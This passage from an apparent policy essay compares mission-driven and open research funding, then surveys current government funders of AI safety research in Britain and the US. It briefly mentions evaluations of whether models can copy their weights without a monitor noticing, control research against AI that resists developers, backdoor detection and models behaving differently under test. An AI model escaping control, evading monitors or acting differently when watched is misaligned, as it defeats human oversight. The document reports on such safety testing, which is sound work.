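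The most famous project was the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. In the first race, in 2004, no vehicle got farther than about eight miles. DARPA held a second race in October 2005, with a $2 million prize for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course of about 130 miles in under ten hours. About 195 teams signed up, including 35 from universities and three from high schools. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford's car Stanley won. When Google started developing driverless cars in 2009, it hired veterans of DARPA's races.

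DARPA set a demanding target for the race but let the teams choose their methods, as it had in the speech program of the 1970s. The race also attracted people who would never have written a proposal to DARPA. But the agency paid the prize only for success, so teams had to find most of the money for their vehicles elsewhere. A prize is a poor substitute for a grant when a group has no other funds or when nobody can define success in advance.

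Another project ended badly even though its relevance was obvious. Total Information Awareness, which DARPA started after the September 11 attacks, was meant to find terrorist plans by searching large collections of data. Congress stopped it over privacy concerns. Cancelling the related computer science research cut DARPA's budget for the field by nearly $80 million in 2004, and Tether later said that he had almost lost the agency over the program. He credited the Grand Challenge, which was much less directly tied to the war, with saving DARPA's reputation.

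These cases show that a mission-driven agency can produce important AI research, but they don't show whether its demands for relevance helped. Finding out would require a comparison group, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done with the same money but without go/no-go reviews.

### Open and specified contests at the Air Force

The closest available comparison comes from the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds applied research by small companies. The Air Force had traditionally run contests on very specific topics, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added open contests, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. It also kept running the contests on specific topics, which the program calls "Conventional".

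Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. In both types of contest, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many applicants won. If a contest had money for ten awards, the companies ranked tenth and eleventh were probably very similar, but only the tenth received money. If such companies later differed greatly, the award was probably the cause.

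The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| A Defense Department contract outside the program | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No clear effect |
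| At least one patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 7 points more likely | No clear effect |
| More awards from the same program | No clear effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

The first result matters most for the argument about relevance. The military could use a company's technology only through a later contract, so these contracts are a fair measure of whether the Air Force got something it wanted. For every 100 companies that narrowly won an open award, about 11 more got such a contract than would have without the award. The estimate for specified awards was negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Officials who described exactly what they needed apparently did worse at getting it than those who let companies decide.

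Open awards also did this with less money. A first-stage open award was about $50,000 for three months, and a specified one was about $150,000 for nine months.

Howell and colleagues think that open contests worked because companies knew about useful technologies that the Air Force had not heard of or had not thought of using. Winners could then show investors that a very large customer was interested. The specified contests tended to produce companies that were good at winning more of them.

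### Did the open contests just attract better companies?

Open contests drew more applicants from places like Silicon Valley and more applicants that already had venture capital. If such companies gain more from any award, the Air Force could have got the same results by inviting them to apply for specified topics. The researchers tested this possibility in several ways.

They first took account of each company's age, size and type of technology, which barely changed the results. They then looked only at the specified contests and used software to measure how much the proposals in each one varied, as a sign of how specific the topic was. Winning had better effects on patents when the topic was less specific. Finally, they examined 507 companies that had applied for a specified award before applying for an open one. Even among these, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense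 contract by about 15 points. The effect on venture capital was much less certain in this group, so the open contests' effect on venture capital may come partly from attracting a different kind of company.

The estimates are imprecise. In the most pessimistic calculation, hidden differences between companies could explain about half of the gap between open and specified awards in later contracts and venture capital. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, and another had an unpaid government position for the study. Still, losing applicants never learned their scores, and no single official could easily raise a company's score above the cutoff, so it would have been hard to rig the comparison. Howell and colleagues published the final version in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025.

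Open contests still included a relevance test, since companies had to look for a partner in the Air Force who might buy the technology. But the Air Force no longer decided in advance which technology would be relevant. The study therefore supports letting researchers make the case for relevance themselves, which is roughly how ARPA treated AI in the 1960s. It provides little evidence about research with no foreseeable customer, such as Stanford's formal reasoning project.

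A small, young research field may also differ from this setting in having no products, no investors and only a few dozen groups able to apply, so an open contest might just fund people the agency already knows. But the main reason for openness should be even stronger in a new field, because officials are less likely to know which approaches are possible.

The 1970 review under the Mansfield Amendment could in principle support a similar study. Army headquarters reinstated some of the projects that its Durham office had rejected, so a researcher could compare the later careers of scientists whose projects were reinstated with those of scientists whose projects stayed rejected. But the reviewers did not use scores with a cutoff, and their reasons for reinstating projects might also have affected the scientists' later success. The sample would also be small, and the results would not cover AI,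 because ARPA disqualified nothing.

### Long grants and short ones

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied two ways of funding biomedical scientists in the United States. These scientists are a closer comparison for university research than companies seeking contracts, which are not much like academic scientists.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people rather than projects. It appoints scientists for five years at a time, is fairly lenient at the first review, and phases out support if it does not renew an appointment. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lasts three to five years and pays for a project described in advance. A scientist whose project fails has a poor chance of renewal.

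The institute chooses outstanding scientists, who would probably do well under any terms. The researchers therefore compared 73 of its appointees with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the appointees and compared how each group's work changed over time.

After appointment, the institute's scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison group. Their output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 96%. They also produced about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. One would expect more successes and more failures if the scientists were taking bigger risks, and their topics also became more varied.

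This is good evidence that the institute's combination of freedom, time, patience, money and prestige works, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. The institute also didn't choose scientists at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. The Air Force study deals with this selection problem more convincingly because it compared applicants on either side of a cutoff.

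The result probably applies only partly to a young field. The institute could be patient because it chose people with excellent records in a mature science. In a new field few people have a long record, so a funder that commits to someone for five years or more takes a bigger risk. Citations are also a less reliable guide when a field is small and its members mostly cite each other.

### The price of changing subject

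Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money a funder must offer to get scientists to change what they work on. NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own subjects, but it also announces competitions on subjects it chooses. Myers compared each announced subject with scientists' previous work and looked at who applied.

Scientists were more likely to enter a competition if it offered more money and if its subject was close to their previous work. Comparing these two effects shows roughly how much extra money it takes to get a scientist to change subject. If a scientist is equally willing to apply for a small grant in a familiar subject and a much larger one in a less familiar subject, that amount is the difference between the two grants. Myers found that even small changes of subject required a lot of money.

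However, Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost. Still, a funder should expect many applicants to be people who already work on something similar, and others to describe their existing work in new terms, as Newell did for ARPA in the 1970s.

The problem could be worse in a small field, because a funder soon runs out of people whose work is already close to what it wants. It then has to pay established scientists to move, or train new ones. Students and recent graduates may be cheaper to attract, since they have invested less in another subject, but Myers's estimates describe established scientists. The estimates are also specific to biomedicine, where changing subject can mean buying new equipment and learning new laboratory methods. Moving between two areas of computer science may cost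 less.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

These studies measure results over a few years, or about a decade at most. Two studies from the 1960s tried to trace the benefits of research over longer periods and reached almost opposite conclusions.

The Defense Department began Project Hindsight in the early 1960s to find out whether its research had been worth the money. Teams of scientists and engineers searched 20 weapons systems for the advances that made each one better than its predecessor. Sherwin and Isenson, who reported the results in Science in 1967, counted 710 such advances. They classified 91% as technology and 9% as science, and almost all of the science had been aimed at a practical need. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science.

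NSF paid for its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), which the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published in 1968. It traced five civilian innovations back to their origins, including the videotape recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill. Of the 341 important events it identified, about 70% were research with no particular mission, 20% were mission-oriented research, and 10% were development.

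Hindsight counted advances from roughly the previous 20 years, while TRACES went back 50 years or more. TRACES found that research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and that about 90% of it was complete ten years before the innovation. Hindsight's shorter period would have missed much of this work.

The start date of a study can change its result a great deal. Suppose a device from 1965 depended on 40 advances. Twenty came between 1915 and 1945, 15 of them from undirected research. The other 20 came between 1945 and 1965, 5 of them from undirected research. In a study that starts in 1945, undirected research accounts for 5 of 20 advances, or 25%. In a study that starts in 1915, it accounts for 20 of 40, or 50%. Both counts are correct, and neither is a better measure of the value of undirected research.

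Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor. This further limited how far back the study looked, because it left out everything that both weapons used, such as the physics behind their electronics. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been very valuable over 50 years or more. They doubted that it brought benefits quickly, and their evidence on that narrower question is fairly good.

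The choice of cases also affected the results. A new weapon usually combines and improves existing technologies, whereas the NSF study chose innovations that had opened up new possibilities. Both studies started from successes, so neither could measure how much research of either kind produced nothing useful. Counting events also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major discovery.

ARPA's reluctance to fund formal reasoning in 1975 would look sensible after 20 years and shortsighted after 50. A young field has no 50-year record. Anyone who evaluates it after ten or fifteen years will be covering an even shorter period than Project Hindsight did, and will probably find that directed work produced most of the visible benefits, regardless of how valuable the exploratory work later proves.

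## Which government bodies fund AI safety research now, and for what purpose?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the largest government funder of AI safety research. Its budget of £60 million for 2026/27 also pays for testing companies' models. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has at most $10 million a year and mainly does testing. Military agencies fund work on making AI reliable and hard to deceive, but don't count it separately. Governments probably provide less than a quarter of AI safety funding worldwide, whereas ARPA may have provided three-quarters of AI funding in the early 1970s.

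Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute's remit narrowed when it was renamed, but spending on alignment (research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) rose afterwards.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It employs more than 100 technical staff, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

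The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk that its staff study:

- cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of AI
- misuse of AI's scientific abilities
- other crime
- AI systems that cause harm without meaningful human oversight
- disruption as AI spreads through the economy and society
- manipulation of people by AI

Much of this work consists of building tests. The staff had built more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks by the time they wrote the agenda. They also had experts work with a model for longer, because automated tests often underestimate what a model can do when a skilled person uses it. Another set of 50 tasks tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the model had to copy out an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing a legitimate job and without a second model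 noticing.

Such work is hard to classify as testing or research. Running an existing test on a new model is a service to the government and the company, but working out how to measure a model's ability to escape control is research.

The staff choose subjects by asking how severe a risk is, whether it threatens national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is well placed to find solutions. They take advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, among others. Ministers can also give instructions. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee chair in February 2025 that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from". He had also launched a team there to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible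 for policing.

The institute therefore spends some of its civilian money on questions that security agencies help set. It does not publish all its methods and aims, and the agenda leaves out its work on dual-use science.

### The institute's budget

DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations". With 2% annual inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £57 million in 2026/27 prices. The four-year total of £240 million was about 0.4% of the department's research budget.

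In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the funding. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise to £100 million a year.

According to the Treasury, the new money is for testing, research and technical standards. The announcement does not mention grants to outside researchers. The same package included £295 million for defenses against biological and cyber threats. One of these defenses is a laboratory that will use AI to detect dangerous pathogens. That spending may reduce the harm people can do with AI, but most of it will not pay for research on AI systems.

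### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund open to researchers around the world. The fund started with more than £15 million and had grown to £27 million when the institute announced the first grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates that announcement to February 20, 2026.

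The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff first judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and the quality of the team. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and the institute funded 60, or about 7.5% of the original applications. That is less than half the 16% success rate that had worried computer scientists applying to NSF in 2005. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000.

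The institute wanted proposals on two questions. One was how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try. The other was how to design systems that do not try in the first place. The institute's announcement describes three of the funded projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
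- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. This might make it easier to predict what kind of model will come out of training.

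No police, intelligence or military user appears in these descriptions. The applicants had to show that their work was relevant to alignment, but apparently not that a particular part of government needed it, which Heilmeier would have asked them to show in 1975.

Government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia provided only part of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The remaining £21.4 million includes contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities, so the UK government's share could be well below that.

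OpenAI and Anthropic help fund a program run by an institute that tests advanced models before their release. Expert reviewers give the grants some protection from company influence. But the institute still has reason not to offend the companies, because it needs their cooperation for its tests and their money for its grants.

In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The 60 projects still have their grants, but researchers who narrowly missed the first round or had planned to apply in the summer have to look elsewhere or wait.

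### Smaller grants

The institute has two other grant programs. Through its first, Systemic Safety Grants, the institute chose 20 projects on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI, for example in financial markets, hospitals and power grids. The government announced the program in May 2024, before the institute changed its name.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, a few weeks after the change. The UK government describes it as a £5 million program for research on subjects such as protecting critical systems and preventing misuse. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund can pay for at least 25 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* explains that the institute normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. The institute also welcomes proposals outside its listed subjects if they concern the safe and secure development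 of AI.

People disagree about whether the institute should fund research at all. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that it should concentrate on what only it can do and not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it must not overstretch them. The institute already funds research, but the concern about staff time is valid, since reading 800 applications and helping 101 groups rewrite their proposals takes experts away from their own research. However, those experts may judge alignment proposals better than officials at a general science agency would.

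### Did the new name change British research?

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. He wrote that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He said other programs in his department covered discrimination.

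Critics thought the institute had changed more than its name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle insisted the renamed institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025).

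Hogarth's statement is only partly right. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, but about fifteen months later it explicitly excluded bias. The new criminal misuse team is also a real change because it needs staff and funding.

The evidence on alignment suggests the opposite. In the letter explaining the new name, Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. A few months later, the institute's alignment team published its plans in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*. The team works on systems that pursue a harmful course of action outside human control. It planned to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and to look for gaps in them that researchers in other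 fields could fill. The Alignment Project followed in July.

The change of vocabulary is still visible in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, which invites work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" and phrases one of its questions in terms of "our collective security". ARPA's managers did something similar in 1970, when they described general research by its military uses and judged that all of it passed the military relevance test. The description may matter little while the same people choose the projects, but a later minister could take the word "security" more literally.

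In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, writes that he initially spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases and 20% on everything else. By the end, he spent 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks. He thinks the institute's friction with the rest of government has in many ways decreased because its good results gave it more freedom. He does not mention the renaming.

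Irving is sympathetic to the institute, which he calls his favorite job and still advises. He explains why the kinds of work differ. Companies have already deployed safeguards against some misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons, so the institute's staff can try to break them. When the staff began studying how to control an AI system that might resist its developers, no company had deployed safeguards of this kind to test, so they had to simulate the defenses and then attack them.

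The budget covers the whole institute, so it is not evidence of whether alignment research gained money at the expense of other research. It seems the new remit ended work on bias, added work on crime, and did not prevent a large increase in alignment grants. Some of that increase came from outside donors and might have happened under the old name too.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

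The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for commercial AI testing and related research.

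Those agreements, which NIST announced on May 5, 2026, gave CAISI access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can test for capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies can take part through a national security task force, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

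CAISI also does "targeted research" under the agreements, but the agreements do not set up a grant program for universities, and the center's budget would leave little money for one. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2026. The British institute's £60 million is about eight times as much, at $1.30 to the pound.

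The Secretary of Commerce sets CAISI's direction. NIST renegotiated the center's earlier agreements with companies to reflect the secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements' new purposes include understanding "the state of international AI competition", which is not a safety question, although a model's abilities matter to both competition and safety.

CAISI's testing seems to have changed less than its instructions, which are the clearest evidence of a new direction. The center still evaluates models for dangerous abilities before release, and it has access to models from more companies than before. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements as focusing on national security risks, including those to cybersecurity and biosecurity. The center has never been a large funder of outside research, so its change of name could not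 have cut many grants.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

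### The NSA's role in testing

CAISI is no longer the main government body in US plans for testing models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified tests that determine which models the system covers. The NSA is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department.

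The order told the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) to design the system. Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that these three only had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the reviews may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. CAISI therefore still has a role, but military and security agencies have more say in what the government looks for.

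It is difficult to tell how the arrangement works in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The center, a think tank critical of the administration, considers the framework voluntary in name only.

American decisions also affect the British institute, which has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A short delay could ruin a test that must finish before a model's release, though it does little harm to a long-term alignment project.

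None of this testing money is research funding of the kind ARPA's contracts provided, because an agency can evaluate every model on the market without paying anyone to find better ways to make models safe.

### Military research programs

The Pentagon does pay for research on the reliability of AI, mostly through DARPA. The agency usually funds a program for a few years with a stated technical aim and then closes it or hands over the results. Several of its recent programs overlap with AI safety:

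- Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to make systems whose decisions their users could understand and appropriately trust.
- Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, from 2019, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a patterned sticker that makes it misidentify an object. DARPA began to hand its tools over to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024.
- AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do.
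- SABER, which DARPA announced in 2025, aims to build a team that attacks AI-equipped battlefield systems to find their weaknesses.

IARPA, which plays a similar role for the US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI program in 2019 to detect "Trojans" in AI models. These are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and can later trigger with a particular word or image.

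DARPA and IARPA chose these problems because soldiers and intelligence analysts need reliable systems. The results can also be useful elsewhere, since a method for finding a planted behavior might help find a harmful one that arose by accident. Current defense research law would allow much more, because a project only has to be of potential interest to the department, so the narrower focus is the agencies' own choice.

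Like the speech program of the 1970s, these programs each have a defined aim and an end date. They have not been renamed, as the two institutes were, and "safety" was never their stated purpose. Adding up their budgets would overstate spending on AI safety, because they also cover much ordinary engineering for military systems.

### The National Science Foundation

In 2023 NSF started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program specifically for AI safety, which funded research on AI systems that remain safe in unfamiliar situations. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in grants that October and accepted a second set of proposals in early 2024.

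The program has no obvious successor of the same kind. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, a cybersecurity program, among the agency's main cross-cutting investments, but not AI safety. NSF may still fund safety projects under either heading, but applicants then have to compete with everyone else in AI or cybersecurity, much as the researchers who lost military contracts in 1970 had to compete with others in their fields.

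The general outlook for American science funding is also poor. The White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The $5 billion in the title is for using AI in science, not for studying AI's risks. As of early December, Congress had not settled the 2027 budgets. Temporary funding was due to run out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

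A bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent could help academic safety researchers without giving them grants. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25. The resource, a pilot program that began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, worries that without it only large companies will be able to do advanced AI research. AI researchers had a similar problem in the 1960s, when few organizations other than ARPA would buy them a computer.

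### ARIA and other countries

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a civilian agency modeled on ARPA. Its program directors, rather than ministers, choose what to fund. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to raise ARIA's total budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but AI safety is a small part of ARIA's work.

ARIA's main contribution to the field is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program it announced in 2024. The program aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a given setting, such as running an electricity grid. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which uses proof to check systems and is related to the work ARPA was reluctant to fund at Stanford in 1975. A newer ARIA program, Scaling Trust, is in the same broad area.

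Cavanaugh and Camilleri want ARIA and the AI Security Institute to work together on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. ARIA could provide the money and the institute could provide technical advice. The two already cooperate through the Alignment Project, to which ARIA contributes.

Canada and Australia also support that fund through their own AI safety institutes. In 2024, Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has kept "safety" in its name and has the same abbreviation as the American CAISI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Germany has established an AI Security Institute, with "security" in its name like Britain's.

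The table separates research funding from testing, and civilian bodies from military and intelligence ones.

| Body | Type | Research it funds elsewhere | Tests new models for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Civilian, with security partners | Alignment, misuse and resilience | Yes |
| CAISI (US) | Civilian, with security partners | No large grant program | Yes |
| NSA (US) | Military intelligence | None under the 2026 order | Yes, in secret |
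| DARPA (US) | Military | Reliable and robust AI | No |
| IARPA (US) | Intelligence | Security of AI models | No |
| NSF (US) | Civilian | Some safety work under wider headings | No |
| ARIA (UK) | Civilian | Mathematical guarantees and trust | No |

### How large is the government share?

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety funding, and people disagree about what it should include. Published budgets allow only a rough estimate. The next table lists them in US dollars per year.

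| Source | Published amount | Rough amount per year | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million for 2026/27 | $78 million | Includes testing and advice, but not the extra £120 million |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Mostly testing |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $19 million | Assumes four years of equal spending |
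| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Assumes equal spending each year |
| Government total | | $114 million | Leaves out DARPA, IARPA, the NSA, NSF and other countries |
| One grant from Coefficient Giving | $160 million | $53 million | Assumes three years and that the recipient gets all of it |
| AI companies | No comparable totals | Unknown | Hard to separate safety from product development |

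The Alignment Project does not have its own row because some of its money probably comes from the budgets already listed.

The government's share depends mostly on what charities and companies spend. If charities give $150 million a year and companies employ 200 safety researchers at $1 million each, including computing, the government's $114 million would be about 25% of the $464 million total. If charities give $300 million and companies spend $1 billion, it would be about 8%. These figures for charities and companies are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range. The companies' figure is especially uncertain because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and part of making a product.

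The government share of research alone is smaller. If half of the British institute's budget and all of CAISI's goes to testing and advice, $65 million remains for research. On the same assumptions, governments would provide between 5% and 16% of the money for research. Including military programs or the £120 million the Treasury promised in October would raise these percentages.

Private donors can now outspend governments on alignment. The research group Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its base grant is $108 million, with another $52 million depending on its hiring and need for computing power. The Alignment Project awarded about $35 million, some of it private money, to 60 projects. The base grant alone is about three times that amount.

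AI safety researchers therefore have more places to apply for funding than AI researchers had in 1975, at least in principle. A group that a government institute turns down can apply to a charity, and some researchers can join a company. But a group may still depend on one funder. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, much as ARPA was for McCarthy's AI work at Stanford, though Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has results.

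## Which AI safety research would relevance demands favour, and which would they cut?

Relevance demands would favour tests for cyber and biological misuse and research on making AI systems robust to attack. They would leave the mathematical theory of alignment and the welfare of AI systems mostly to civilian and charitable funders. Interpretability and the supervision of very capable systems would probably keep some military money, but researchers would have to fit the work to military operators' needs. Because safety researchers have several possible funders and the armed forces already use AI widely, these researchers are more likely to see their work redirected than to lose their funding outright.

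### Six lines of work under three tests

AI safety research ranges from work with users waiting for it to work that may never have any:

- Misuse tests measure how much a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon.
- Robustness research tries to keep an AI system working properly when somebody is trying to fool or corrupt it.
- Interpretability research tries to find out how a model computes its answers.
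- Supervision research, also known as scalable oversight, looks for ways to check the work of systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- The mathematical theory of alignment looks for general principles, and if possible proofs, about when a trained system will pursue the aims its developers intend.
- AI welfare research asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so.

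The table applies the strict rule of 1969, the current rule and Heilmeier's question to each of them. The judgments are the author's own.

| Line of work | "Direct and apparent" relationship to a military function | "Potential interest" to the department | Who needs it and will pay now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse tests | Yes, for example to protect military networks | Yes | Security agencies and government AI institutes, which already pay |
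| Robustness | Yes, if the project names a military system | Yes | Any service that uses AI near an enemy |
| Interpretability | Only for tools that a particular operator would use | Yes | DARPA, for such tools, but few offices for general understanding |
| Supervision | Doubtful, since the connection takes several steps | Yes | DARPA, for checking AI's scientific work |
| Mathematical theory | No | Yes, if an official is willing to argue for it | No military office, though the UK AI Security Institute pays |
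| AI welfare | No | Arguable, but unlikely in practice | Charities only |

The current law would stop almost none of this research. Even AI welfare research could qualify if the Secretary of Defense wanted it to. An official could argue that soldiers might hesitate to shut down a system they believed could suffer, and that the department should know whether they were right. Heilmeier's question separates the six kinds of research much more sharply, as it did for AI research in 1975.

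The clearest current example of a relevance test for safety research is AI Forge, a program for university teams that DARPA and NSF run with CAISI's help. Its guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges in interpretability, robustness and AI control (techniques for keeping a system within the limits people set). The agencies drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The customers for the research therefore helped to write its questions, whereas Heilmeier wanted researchers to find a customer for their ideas.

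Robustness research would easily pass a military relevance test. A military user would want defences against attackers who plant a few manipulated files in a model's training data, and against enemies who use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second.

Interpretability has to change more. The guide calls for "operational interpretability", which researchers must measure with "mission-relevant benchmarks". Suppose a group wants to understand how a model represents the fact that it is being tested. The group might instead propose to AI Forge a tool that warns an operator when a model behaves differently under test. The tool would be valuable, and building it might require some of the same research. But the group could meet its benchmark without understanding why the tool works, and would then have little reason to continue with its original question.

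Research on supervising AI fares better than one might expect. One challenge in the guide is how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research "even when they surpass human expertise", and the guide lists scalable oversight among the methods that need work. It also calls on researchers to test whether the AI systems that act as judges are reliable. This is close to the general problem of supervision, although an AI scientist that makes honest mistakes is easier to supervise than one that tries to mislead its supervisors.

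None of the 15 challenges is about the general theory of alignment, though a theorist could probably contribute to the one on provably secure containment. But a security body can choose to fund theory. The AI Security Institute chose projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science for its alignment grants. Applicants had to connect their work to risks to "our collective security", but the institute also invited proposals on problems it had not listed. In practice this is a "potential interest" test, in which staff who know the field decide what is of interest.

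AI welfare is the only one of the six that people in national security are likely to oppose on principle. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), an article on a national-security news site, calls AI systems "internally hollow" and warns that belief in their consciousness would undermine existing political and ethical frameworks. Research could support or refute that view, but an official who already holds it has no reason to fund the research. Charities have offered funding instead. Longview's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, invited applications for grants and fellowships to study the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems.

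### The case for relevance demands

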